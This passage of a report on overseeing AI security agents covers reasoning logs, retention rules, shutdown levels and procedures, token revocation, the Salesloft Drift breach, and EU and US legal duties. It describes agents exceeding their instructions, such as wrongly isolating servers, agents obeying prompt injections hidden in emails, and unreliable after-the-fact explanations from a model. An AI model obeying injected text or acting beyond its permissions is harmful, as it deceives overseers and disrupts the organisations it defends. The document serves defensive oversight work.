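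An investigator should treat such text as a source of leads. If the reasoning contains "the email tells me to ignore this alert", that is good evidence of a prompt injection, and the investigator can check it against the email. If the reasoning doesn't mention the email's instruction, that is only weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. If the text includes a claim that the model checked the travel calendar, but the gateway has no record of the request, the investigator should rely on the gateway's record. The joint guidance also recommends looking for differences between agents' stated intentions and their actions.

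An explanation that the model writes after the incident deserves less weight. If someone asks "Why did you disable this account?", the model generates a new answer from whatever is now in its context, and that answer may be plausible but made up. Some suppliers also provide only a summary of the reasoning, so the log should indicate whether the text is the original or a summary. None of this text is enough on its own to clear an agent or to blame a person who approved its action.

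### Volume, secrets and personal data

Logging the model's full input at every step can take a lot of storage because the software resends most of the earlier text each time. Suppose a case has 30 steps and each adds 20 kilobytes. Saving the full input at every step takes 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 30), or 9,300 kilobytes. Saving each piece once, along with a list of the pieces each step used, takes about 600 kilobytes. At 500 cases a day, this reduces a year's storage from about 1.7 terabytes to 110 gigabytes. An investigator can still rebuild every input exactly if the lists keep the pieces in order.

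Inputs and commands may contain passwords or access tokens. Li and colleagues warn that agents can leak tokens and session details through logs, and someone who steals a valid token may be able to use it at once. The gateway should replace each secret with a label before it hashes and writes the entry, since removing the secret later would break the hash chain. If the labels come from a hash that uses a secret key, the investigator can see that the same token appeared in two places without being able to use it.

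Personal data causes a similar conflict. An agent that investigates a phishing email may copy details of an employee's medical appointment into the log, and AWS notes that everyone who later reads that log creates a data protection concern. But the organisation can't delete those details from a log designed to prevent deletion. It can instead keep the email in a separate encrypted store and put only a reference and a keyed hash in the permanent log. When the organisation no longer needs the email, it can delete it and the chain stays valid.

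Fatouros and colleagues also prefer logging references to sensitive evidence rather than copies of it. But a reference to an email becomes useless if the mail system deletes the email after 30 days. When an agent acts on an email, the SOC should therefore save its own protected copy and keep it until the case is closed and any dispute is over.

### How long to keep the records

M-21-31, a US federal rule that many guides still cite, is no longer in force. Issued in 2021, it required agencies to keep most logs for 30 months. Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, replaced it with M-26-14 on 22 May 2026. He explains that keeping large amounts of data without a clear use was neither practical nor cost-effective for most agencies. Splunk, which sells log software, also describes the change in its paper *M-26-14* as a move away from storing raw logs mainly for compliance.

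Under the new rule, logs must be searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts can use searchable logs immediately, while retrievable logs may first have to be restored from an archive. The memorandum's maturity table conflicts with this rule, since it requires only three months of searchable logs at the third level, which agencies must reach, so the six-month minimum is the safer reading.

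The deadlines depend on when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its logging guidance. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives the date as 20 August 2026, so agencies have until 18 November 2026 to submit their plans and until 6 July 2027 to reach the third level. The rule doesn't cover national security systems or private companies.

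This rule's minimum list covers the identity behind an operation, the data affected and changes to privileges. It omits prompts, model versions and the policy rule that allowed an action, so an agency has to log these as well to reconstruct what an agent did.

Microsoft recommends keeping logs in the form used for analysis for 90 to 180 days, with a separate setting for longer storage. Longer storage matters because some mistakes are discovered months later. If an agent deletes a supplier's message in January and a contract dispute begins in September, a log kept for 180 days will no longer contain the deletion, but an archive that meets the federal minimum will.

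An organisation can keep different records for different periods. Entries about actions, approvals and versions are small and contain relatively little private information, so keeping them for two years may be reasonable. Full prompts and copies of emails are larger and more sensitive, so the organisation could delete them after six months. Legal duties, including those under EU law, may require keeping records longer. Deletion should stop automatically for records related to any case under investigation, because an investigator may not know which ones matter until late in the investigation.

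## How is an agent or integration switched off?

Switching off an AI security agent means closing the program that runs it and withdrawing its access from every connected system. If a team only closes the program, the agent's credentials may still work, and another system may restart the program. The organisation also needs people or fixed playbooks to take over the agent's defensive work.

### Five levels of shutdown

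An order to stop an agent can mean several things. The triggers and decision-makers in this table are illustrative.

| Level | Effect | Typical trigger | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new actions | The agent starts nothing new | Several wrong isolations in an hour | Any analyst on duty |
| Reduce authority | The agent investigates but can only recommend actions | A failed rollback drill or an outdated change calendar | The SOC supervisor, or the external check automatically |
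| Stop the running agent | Its processes and sub-agents end | Signs of prompt injection | Any analyst on duty |
| Disable one integration | One connected system refuses the agent's credentials | A stolen token or a breach at a supplier | The SOC supervisor or the system's owner |
| Remove the agent permanently | The organisation deletes its identities, credentials and memory | A replacement agent or the end of a contract | The agent's business owner, with the SOC's agreement |

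Reducing an agent's authority works well when the team doubts the agent's choice of actions but still trusts its investigations. It is not enough if someone may be manipulating the agent, because even an agent that can only search mailboxes may expose what it finds.

The people on duty need the technical permission to give these orders. Microsoft gives the Security Administrator role the power to pause or remove its Phishing Triage Agent. If nobody on the night shift holds that role, the staff may be able to see the agent making mistakes but not stop it. Kang and colleagues give the SOC supervisor authority to halt the agent, and let an outside monitoring provider hold back actions awaiting approval.

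Permission to stop an agent needn't include permission to restart it. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, an agent can have a sponsor, a person accountable for its purpose. A sponsor can disable the agent but can't re-enable it, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This makes sense because an analyst may recognise that something is wrong without knowing when it is safe to resume.

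Inactivity can also trigger a shutdown. Entra Diff describes a preview policy that notifies an agent's owner after 60 idle days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy removes forgotten agents, but a SOC should exempt any agent it keeps for emergencies.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose agent-ir-02, the agent that disabled Costa's account, begins isolating laptops at 02:15 and the night analyst can't see why. The analyst has no time to compile a list of everything that lets the agent act or start, so one needs to exist already. The list includes webhooks, which are automatic messages one system sends another when something happens.

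| Item | Example | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own account | Disable it in the identity system |
| Borrowed account | The agent searches mail as J. Okafor | Disconnect the agent and end its sessions |
| Tokens and keys | A key for the endpoint product | Revoke it in the endpoint product |
| Webhook | The mail system starts the agent when someone reports an email | Delete it in the mail system |
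| Scheduled job | A search of login records at 03:00 | Disable it in the scheduler |
| Sub-agent | An agent that agent-ir-02 started | Stop it and cancel its permissions |

It is easy to overlook that an agent may share an account with a person. Microsoft lets customers run a Security Copilot agent on an existing user's account, and the agent inherits that person's access. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock out its owner, who may be the analyst handling the incident.

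With the inventory open, the team can work through these steps:

1. Set the external check to refuse every request from the agent and its sub-agents.
2. Start the fixed playbooks that replace the agent, and call an analyst to handle what they can't.
3. Disable the agent's identity, then revoke its keys and permissions on each receiving system. Someone with a stolen key could go around the external check, so the first step isn't enough.
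4. Remove the webhooks and scheduled jobs that could start the agent again.
5. Save the agent's memory and task queue, then end its processes. Ending them first may destroy evidence.
6. Finish or reverse the agent's incomplete work.
7. Test that every system refuses the agent.

The sixth step can involve several systems. If the agent was removing a message from 3,000 mailboxes and stopped after 1,200, someone has to finish the job or restore the 1,200 messages. The endpoint product may also hold an order to isolate a laptop that is switched off, and unless someone cancels the order, the product will isolate the laptop when its owner turns it on the next morning. Blocks with a time limit also need attention because the agent can no longer renew them. An address that it blocked at 02:00 for an hour will be reachable again at 03:00.

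For the last step, the team can use a test token obtained for the agent's identity before the shutdown. It should try a harmless search and a dummy action on every connected system. Administrators can filter Microsoft Entra's sign-in logs by type of agent, but an attacker using an existing token doesn't have to sign in again, so the team also has to look for the agent's identity in the connected systems' own logs. It also has to repeat the test after the longest-lived token should have expired.

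### Why deleting the agent can leave its access alive

An agent's program, identity and permissions are separate, and often in different systems. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a virtual machine can use a managed identity, which lets its software reach other systems without a stored password. According to Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations*, Azure deletes a system-assigned identity along with its machine, but a user-assigned identity remains until someone deletes it. Several machines can share a user-assigned identity. If a SOC deletes the machine that ran its agent, anyone who can run code on another machine with the same identity can still use the agent's permissions.

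Deletion can also be slow. Entra creates agent identities from a parent record called a blueprint. After an administrator deletes the blueprint, a background task deletes its agent identities, but Microsoft warns that this may take hours or days. Microsoft recommends disabling a blueprint instead when the aim is to pause or investigate an agent. Before a permanent deletion, it is still safest to disable each agent identity separately.

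Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to the user accounts that some agents have. According to its deletion guide, the background task removes these accounts too, but according to its FAQ, they remain, unable to log in, until someone deletes them manually. An administrator should check for leftover accounts.

The identity system does not manage keys that other products issue. If the endpoint product gave the agent a key, that key may work until someone revokes it in that product, even if the agent no longer exists in Entra.

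### Why a revoked token may still work

After an agent logs in, the identity system gives it an access token, a short-lived credential that it presents with each request. The receiving system usually checks only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether anyone has since disabled the agent. Disabling the agent therefore stops it from getting new tokens but doesn't cancel those it already has.

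Microsoft says an ordinary access token in Entra lasts a random 60 to 90 minutes, or 75 on average. An agent that acts for a user may also have a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Refresh tokens last 90 days by default in most cases.

Suppose agent-ir-02 receives a new token at 02:19 and an administrator disables its identity at 02:20. The table compares this case with several others, using Microsoft's documented limits.

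| Situation | Documented limit | When access could end |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving system supports early revocation | A delay of up to 15 minutes | By 02:35 |
| The receiving system relies on the token's expiry time | 60 to 90 minutes from issue | Between 03:19 and 03:49 |
| The agent has a managed identity, and the administrator only removes it from a group | A cache of around 24 hours | About 02:19 the next day |
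| An application has issued its own session to the agent | Set by the application | When that session expires or the application ends it |
| The team stops the program but leaves the identity and refresh token valid | 90 days | About three months later |

In the second case, an attacker with a copy of the token can keep using it for up to 89 minutes. If the shutdown comes at a random moment, the average is about 38 minutes, because the token will on average be roughly halfway through its life. An agent often has a separate token for each system, and its access lasts until the last one expires.

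Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies the receiving system directly when someone disables an account. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that the receiving system can then refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired. With this in place, Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours because it no longer relies on their expiry. But if the notification has no effect, a longer-lived token gives an attacker more time.

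The protection is also narrower for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for Microsoft 365 data. The software's developers have to opt in, and managed identities don't qualify. In michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a practitioner deleted an application's identity and could still send requests for up to 24 hours after the token was issued. This was one person's test, and missing licences may explain the result. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also found the coverage "considerably less rosy" than Microsoft's description.

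Administrators can also cut off a suspicious application quickly by marking its identity as compromised, and guidance on this method has been available since August 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) notes that the method works only if the application's tokens carry the marker for early revocation. A separate policy must then stop the application from signing in again.

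Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes and found that this made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. A SOC can instead remove the agent's permissions on the receiving systems, where the change may take effect at the next request. It can also configure those systems to accept the agent's tokens only from the gateway's network address. Closing the gateway would then stop the agent at once, and a stolen token would not work from any other address.

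### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from hundreds of organisations. Drift's customers faced the same problem as a SOC that has to disconnect a supplier's agent, although Drift was not a security agent.

Salesloft, which supplies Drift, held OAuth tokens that let Drift reach customers' data in other services without their passwords. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. A Google analyst said in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach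 via Drift AI* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The main thefts from customers' Salesforce databases took place between 8 and 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but didn't tell them about the token theft, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out.

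Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned on 23 August that it was among the victims. By 25 August it had decided to go further than Salesloft advised. It disabled Drift's user account and revoked the integration's client ID and secrets, according to Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025). It also removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems.

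The compromise turned out to extend beyond Salesforce. On 28 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The intruders had also used Drift's email integration to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Google revoked the tokens involved and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. Krebs on Security reports that Salesforce blocked Drift from its platform on 28 August, and from its products Slack and Pardot.

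These steps came too late to prevent the known thefts from Salesforce. Salesloft revoked the tokens two days after the last known theft, and the intruders had finished taking Cloudflare's data six days before anyone notified Cloudflare. A faster shutdown procedure would have helped Cloudflare only if Cloudflare had noticed the unusual access itself. Customers therefore need to monitor what each integration does, as well as be able to disconnect it.

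Revoking Drift's tokens also did not disable the passwords and keys in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched the data and found 104 of its own API tokens, which are keys that software uses to access Cloudflare's services. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* advised customers to replace the credentials of every outside application connected to Drift. To do this, a customer needed a list of those connections and the data each could read. The list for a SOC agent would probably be longer, because investigators give it access to mail, login records and files.

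Salesloft, which supplied Drift, could revoke the Salesforce connections of all its customers, including those who didn't yet know about the attack. Cloudflare, one of those customers, could disable Drift's account in its own systems without waiting for Salesloft to understand the breach. An organisation should therefore require its supplier to revoke access and report breaches quickly, and keep its own off switch that works even if the supplier is slow or compromised.

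### Two independent ways to halt

Kang and colleagues require that a qualified operator be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels. Each channel should work alone, because if both were needed, a fault in either could prevent the shutdown. For example, an analyst might disable the agent in the identity system, and a network engineer might disconnect its gateway using a local emergency account.

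Two shutdown buttons that depend on the same login system aren't independent. In Kang and colleagues' mass-lockout scenario, the supervisor might be unable to log in to press either one. Suppose each button fails in 5% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of attempts. But if both buttons need a login system that is down 2% of the time, both fail in at least 2% of attempts.

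The framework also requires a halt to reduce the agent's authority without opening new routes for attackers. However, Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that disabling agent identities may cause some Microsoft products to fail or to fall back to standard service principals, which lack the tracking and controls designed for agents. A drill should check whether the agent has stopped and which identities are active after the halt.

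Entra can also block all agent identities in an organisation from getting new tokens. Microsoft advises administrators to test this policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked. In an emergency, someone has to remember to switch it to blocking. Microsoft says changes to such policies can take up to a day to reach some services, so this is a poor choice for either of the two channels.

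### Australia's rules for government agencies

Australia added rules on AI agents to its technical standard for government in June 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expects authorised staff to be able to pause or stop a system if risks emerge.

The Digital Transformation Agency's Statement AGT.8 requires agencies to continuously monitor each agent and its interactions, including whether it stays within its permissions. Agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central system that tracks which agents are running and may recommend or automate the response to an incident. This monitoring can show that an agent needs to be stopped, but AGT.8 contains no shutdown procedure.

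The shutdown requirement is in Statement 41, which predates the rules on agents. Criterion 147 requires agencies to securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to an AI system. The Digital Transformation Agency adds that, for agents, this includes their processes, data, memory, tools and logs. An agency should archive the logs before removing them, or it may destroy the evidence of why it shut the agent down.

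The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends kill switches that halt agents rapidly, and warns that slow decommissioning can leave access open. The kill switch is part of its best-practice guidance, but criterion 147 doesn't include one, set a deadline or require a second halt channel. An agency could therefore meet the criterion with a careful retirement process and still be unable to stop an agent in the middle of the night.

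### When switching off helps the attacker

An intruder may want the SOC's agent switched off. The intruder could trigger false alarms until the agent has isolated so many uncompromised laptops that a supervisor halts it, or could steal an account with permission to halt it.

The earlier laptop example can help with the decision. It counts a wrong isolation as 1 unit of harm and a delayed response to a real attack as 20. Suppose a fault makes the agent isolate ten innocent laptops a night, although it still contains real attacks. Leaving it on then causes 10 units of harm a night.

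| Situation | Chance of a real attack tonight | Expected cost of switching off | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update caused the false alarms | 5% | 1 unit | Switch off |
| Someone seems to have planted them | 80% | 16 units | Leave on |
| Someone seems to have planted them, but playbooks stop half of all attacks | 80% | 8 units | Switch off |

These figures are invented, but they show why the supervisor should ask what caused the false alarms before halting the agent. The risk of halting it also depends heavily on what replaces it. With good playbooks, the SOC can stop an agent it no longer trusts without too much risk. If the intruder controls the agent's decisions, the second row no longer applies, because the agent may not contain the real attack either.

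The playbooks need their own credentials, so that revoking the agent's access doesn't stop them. The SOC can test them by switching the agent off for a planned hour and sending test alerts. It should do this on a night shift too, when fewer analysts are available to cover the gaps.

Someone also has to decide what happens when a component fails without warning. A system fails open if activity continues after a control stops working, and fails closed if the activity stops. The right choice depends on the component:

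| What stops working | Failing open | Failing closed | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The external check | The agent acts without limits | The agent can't act | Closed |
| The log | The agent acts without a record | The agent can't act | Closed |
| The agent that reviews incoming email | Mail arrives without its verdict | All mail waits | Open, if the ordinary filters still work |
| The agent that renews blocks | Blocks expire on time | Blocks remain | Closed for confirmed attacks, open for the rest |

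The first two defaults limit the agent, while the last two concern the organisation's work. A company might tolerate a morning without email, but a hospital may not be able to, so each organisation has to make these choices for itself. Every failure should trigger an alert to a person. Otherwise, a system that fails open may leave the organisation unprotected for days without anyone noticing.

It is safer to let one person stop the agent, and have the system immediately start the playbooks and call a second person, than to require two people to approve a shutdown. An intruder who stops the agent would then draw attention to the attack. Requiring two approvals would make a stolen account less useful to an intruder, but it would let a faulty agent keep running while the first person looks for the second.

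### Switching the agent back on

Kang and colleagues require a review after each halt. A SOC could set the following conditions for a restart:

- The team has found the cause and removed it.
- The agent has new credentials, and every system refuses the old ones.
- Someone has settled the incomplete work and cancelled old commands.
- Both halt channels have passed a new test.
- A named person who wasn't operating the agent at the time approves the restart.

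If the team can't find the cause, it can let the agent investigate and recommend actions, but a person should approve each action until the agent has built up a new track record.

Restoring a deleted agent may take longer than enabling a disabled one. Entra keeps deleted agent identities for 30 days, but once a background task has removed them, an administrator has to restore each one individually. Microsoft notes that restoring their parent doesn't bring them back.

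Re-enabling an account also takes time. If an agent uses a person's account, its access may return to different services at different times. Microsoft gives a typical delay of 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange, its email service. An agent that starts an investigation 20 minutes after the account is enabled might be able to search files but not mail, so it could miss a phishing email and wrongly clear the alert. The agent should stay paused until every integration passes a test.

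When the agent is switched back on, its first task should be a known case that a person starts manually. Microsoft's *Manage Security Copilot agents* suggests a similar one-time run to check a changed configuration. The agent can help analysts sort through the alerts that accumulated during the shutdown, but it should be allowed to take containment actions only on new alerts. Otherwise, if 300 old alerts are waiting, it might isolate laptops on evidence that is hours out of date.

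## Which rules are legally binding, and who answers for a wrong action?

Most rules for AI security agents are advice. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on logs and human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems, and an ordinary security operations agent probably isn't one. Two other EU laws apply whether or not an organisation uses AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, and the NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, health and transport. If an agent wrongly shuts down a customer service, the organisation may have to report the outage under one of these laws, and it usually answers to its customers as well.

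### Law, government rules, advice and proposals

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other US agencies published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though deployers can use them too.

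| Source | Whom it binds | Limits and oversight | Logs | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | | | | |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Oversight by competent people | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | A safe way to stop the system |
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Access and change controls | Records of all technology incidents | Response and recovery plans, but no specific off switch |
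| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, through national law | Security measures that management approves | Incident reports, with details in national law | Continuity plans, but no specific off switch |
| **Rules for government bodies** | | | | |
| Memorandum M-26-14 | US federal agencies | None for agents | Six months searchable, a year retrievable | None |
| Digital Transformation Agency's AI standard | Australian government agencies | Defined decision points and approvals | Reasoning logs that people can audit | Secure decommissioning, with kill switches as best practice |
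| **Voluntary guidance** | | | | |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | Nobody | Low-risk tasks, with approval for high-impact actions | Logs the agent can't alter | Priority for containment and reversibility |
| Australian Signals Directorate's cyber defence guidance | Nobody | Narrow, preapproved and reversible actions | Traceable actions | Questions for vendors about disabling AI |
| The ten US practices | Nobody | Least privilege | A monitored gateway | Ways to block or terminate agents quickly |
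| **Research proposal** | | | | |
| SecODD, by Kang and colleagues | Nobody | An operating envelope and four control states | Tamper-evident logs | Two independent ways to halt |

The other research designs, such as Fernandez's protocol and the three approval tiers of Fatouros and colleagues, have no legal force either. An organisation can make any of them binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

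Voluntary guidance can also matter after an incident. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the joint guidance isn't law but may influence regulators' expectations and industry standards. A customer's lawyer could ask why a company ignored advice from six national agencies. A company that lets its agent do more than the guidance recommends should therefore write down its reasons beforehand.

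The ten US practices fit many SOC mistakes poorly. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. A SOC also needs to investigate mistakes that may fall outside this definition. An agent that obeys a prompt injection has been instructed, although by an attacker, and an agent that isolates the wrong server within its permissions may not have compromised any control.

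### The status of NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, including AI used for defence. It was still unfinished in mid-November 2026. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025, set a comment deadline of 30 January 2026 and planned an initial public draft for later that year. It held three working sessions in April and May, but the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered only the preliminary draft.

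"SI" stands for "super intelligence." According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directed federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

A vendor that claims to follow the profile is therefore following a draft. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that the final version will be voluntary for most organisations. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may still use the profile to judge whether security was "reasonable", but this is a lawyer's prediction and courts may not adopt it.

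NIST also plans to update its incident-response guide to account for AI and to study what to change in its logging guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An organisation that cites either document in a contract should specify the version.

### Is a SOC agent high-risk under the AI Act?

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk purposes, including use as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". This could exclude an agent that only defends a power company against cyberattacks, but recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create rules of their own.

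The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this exclusion to a tool that monitors an electricity grid's networks and alerts security staff, and that works separately from the systems controlling the grid. A SOC agent that can isolate computers does more than monitor and alert. If it mistakenly isolated a control-room computer and operators then failed to notice a dangerous fault, the mistake would endanger people even though the agent's purpose was cybersecurity.

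Two texts make this case uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, supports the exclusion by clarifying that a safety function must be part of the system's intended purpose. But the amended definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also covers a component if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Under the Commission's draft guidelines, controlling another system that performs a safety function can also count as a safety function, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

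The exclusion probably covers an agent that protects a power company's office laptops. If the agent can act on grid controls, the company needs legal advice. It could also keep the agent out of those systems, which would reduce both the legal doubt and the damage a wrong action could do.

The Act's employment rules are more likely to affect ordinary companies. AI that monitors and evaluates people's performance at work is high-risk, and a system that profiles people can't use the Act's exemption for lower-risk tools (Faegre Drinker, 2026). An agent that checks whether someone has stolen an employee's password is assessing a login, but it is probably high-risk if it also scores each employee's reliability and sends the scores to managers.

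Adding human approval wouldn't change this. Using one agent to calculate the scores and another to report them wouldn't either, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together (Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises both points). A company that uses a general-purpose agent this way may become its legal "provider", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). It would then need detailed technical documentation and a formal declaration that the system complies with the Act.

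The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026. Even the final version won't be legally binding, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes, but it will be the best available indication of how regulators will classify systems.

### What high-risk status would require

Four articles of the AI Act cover the logs and human oversight of high-risk systems.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
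|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

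These requirements are less specific than much of the technical advice. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or a copy of every prompt. Article 14 doesn't require two independent ways to halt the system, but it does require a design that helps people remain aware of automation bias.

Articles 19 and 26 could leave a gap in the records when a SOC rents an agent, because the vendor may hold the prompt logs while the SOC holds the command logs. If the vendor deletes its logs after six months and the SOC keeps its own for two years, an investigator in month eight will have the agent's commands but not the prompts it received.

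The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain EU product-safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. This was partly because the technical standards that providers can use to show compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had appeared by then.

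Article 4 of the Act, as amended, requires every organisation that uses AI to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, even if the AI isn't high-risk. For a SOC, training analysts to recognise its agent's typical mistakes would be a sensible way to do this.

### DORA and NIS2

DORA and NIS2 both define an incident by its effect on systems, data or services, so an outage can count even if there was no attacker. If a bank's security agent isolates a payment server by mistake, the bank may have to report the resulting outage. Organisations only have to report serious incidents to the authorities, and the tests for seriousness include service disruption and financial loss.

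| Step | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Second report | Within 72 hours of the first | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within a month of the second | Within a month of the second |

If a bank discovers a wrong isolation at 03:20 and classifies it as major at 04:00, its first report is due by 08:00. The night shift therefore needs to know who can classify an incident and how to reach them. Financial firms follow DORA's incident rules instead of those in NIS2. Other organisations need to check their national law, because each country implements the NIS2 directive separately.

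Both laws also affect how an organisation manages an agent before anything goes wrong. NIS2 requires measures for access control, incident handling, backups and supplier security. DORA has more detailed rules, including controls on system changes, tests of recovery plans and minimum terms for technology contracts. Senior management must approve and oversee these measures under both laws. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its compliance when it uses an outside supplier.

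DORA Article 17 requires firms to record incidents and significant cyber threats, and AI Act Article 14 covers human oversight. Neither article requires an append-only log, although Fatouros and colleagues say both do. More detailed rules under DORA require firms to protect logs against tampering, and an append-only log is one way to do so.

### One wrongful shutdown, four parties

Suppose an online shop uses a vendor's agent, and an outside monitoring provider watches the alerts at night. At 02:14 the agent makes the ORD-02 mistake described earlier and isolates the order server during an approved file migration. The provider sees the isolation at 02:20. The provider's contract requires it to call the shop's SOC supervisor within ten minutes, but it doesn't call until 03:15. An analyst finds the mistake at 03:20, and the service returns at 03:32.

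Kang and colleagues propose recording each party's role, authority, duty and evidence. They put the organisation and its supervisor in one row, but the table below lists them separately because a supervisor may have no power to buy or connect a missing system.

| Role | Authority | Duty | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop, which deployed the agent | Set the agent's limits and suspend it | Keep the operating envelope up to date and test rollback | Envelope versions and drill records | It never connected the change calendar |
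| SOC supervisor | Halt or override the agent | Respond to calls and review serious actions | Call log and override record | The supervisor responded as soon as the provider called |
| AI vendor | Update the agent and withdraw unsafe playbooks | Test the agent and disclose its known limits | Test reports and version records | It didn't test bulk file changes or disclose the gap |
| Monitoring provider | Hold back actions that await approval | Watch alerts, preserve records and escalate on time | Escalation log | It called 45 minutes late |

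The shop bears most of the responsibility for the isolation, because it chose to let the agent act and only it could have connected the calendar. The provider bears much of the responsibility for how long the outage lasted. If the provider had called at 02:30 and the later steps had taken the same time, the service would have returned at 02:47, after 33 minutes instead of 78.

The vendor's share of the responsibility depends partly on what it told customers. The shop would have had little reason to blame the vendor if the documents had warned against letting the agent act during bulk file changes, but the missing test would matter much more if the vendor had advertised safe ransomware containment on production servers.

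The supervisor did nothing wrong here. Ignoring a call from the provider at 02:30 would have been wrong, unless the shop had put one exhausted person on call for the tenth night in a row. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance leaves accountability with "the human cyber defender". That is a good reason not to blame the software, but it would be unfair to blame an employee who had no time, information or authority to intervene.

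These findings don't determine whom the customers can pursue. A customer with a contract would normally claim against the shop, which could then try to recover money from the vendor or provider under its own contracts with them.

### Seven conditions of due care

Kang and colleagues also propose a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", seven conditions for showing that an organisation took due care. A deployment must meet all seven to qualify. The results below add further invented facts to the ORD-02 case.

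| Condition | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A versioned envelope and a list of forbidden actions | Both exist, but the envelope omits migrations | Doubtful |
| Advance authorisation and prompt review of high-impact actions | Nobody had authorised the agent to disable a critical service account | Fail |
| Independent testing within the envelope | No test included bulk file changes | Fail |
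| Tamper-evident logs | The logs are complete | Pass |
| Safety updates within the vendor's deadline | The shop installed them on time | Pass |
| Regular rehearsals of override and rollback | The last one succeeded | Pass |
| Incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | The shop sent the reports on time | Pass |

The shop meets four conditions but doesn't qualify. The last condition resembles the NIS2 timetable, but a report under this framework wouldn't replace one that the law requires.

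Their accountability formula, introduced with Scenario A, has three terms. The weight α applies to an action outside the envelope, β to the chance that nobody could have intervened in time, and γ to a material failure of any of the seven conditions.

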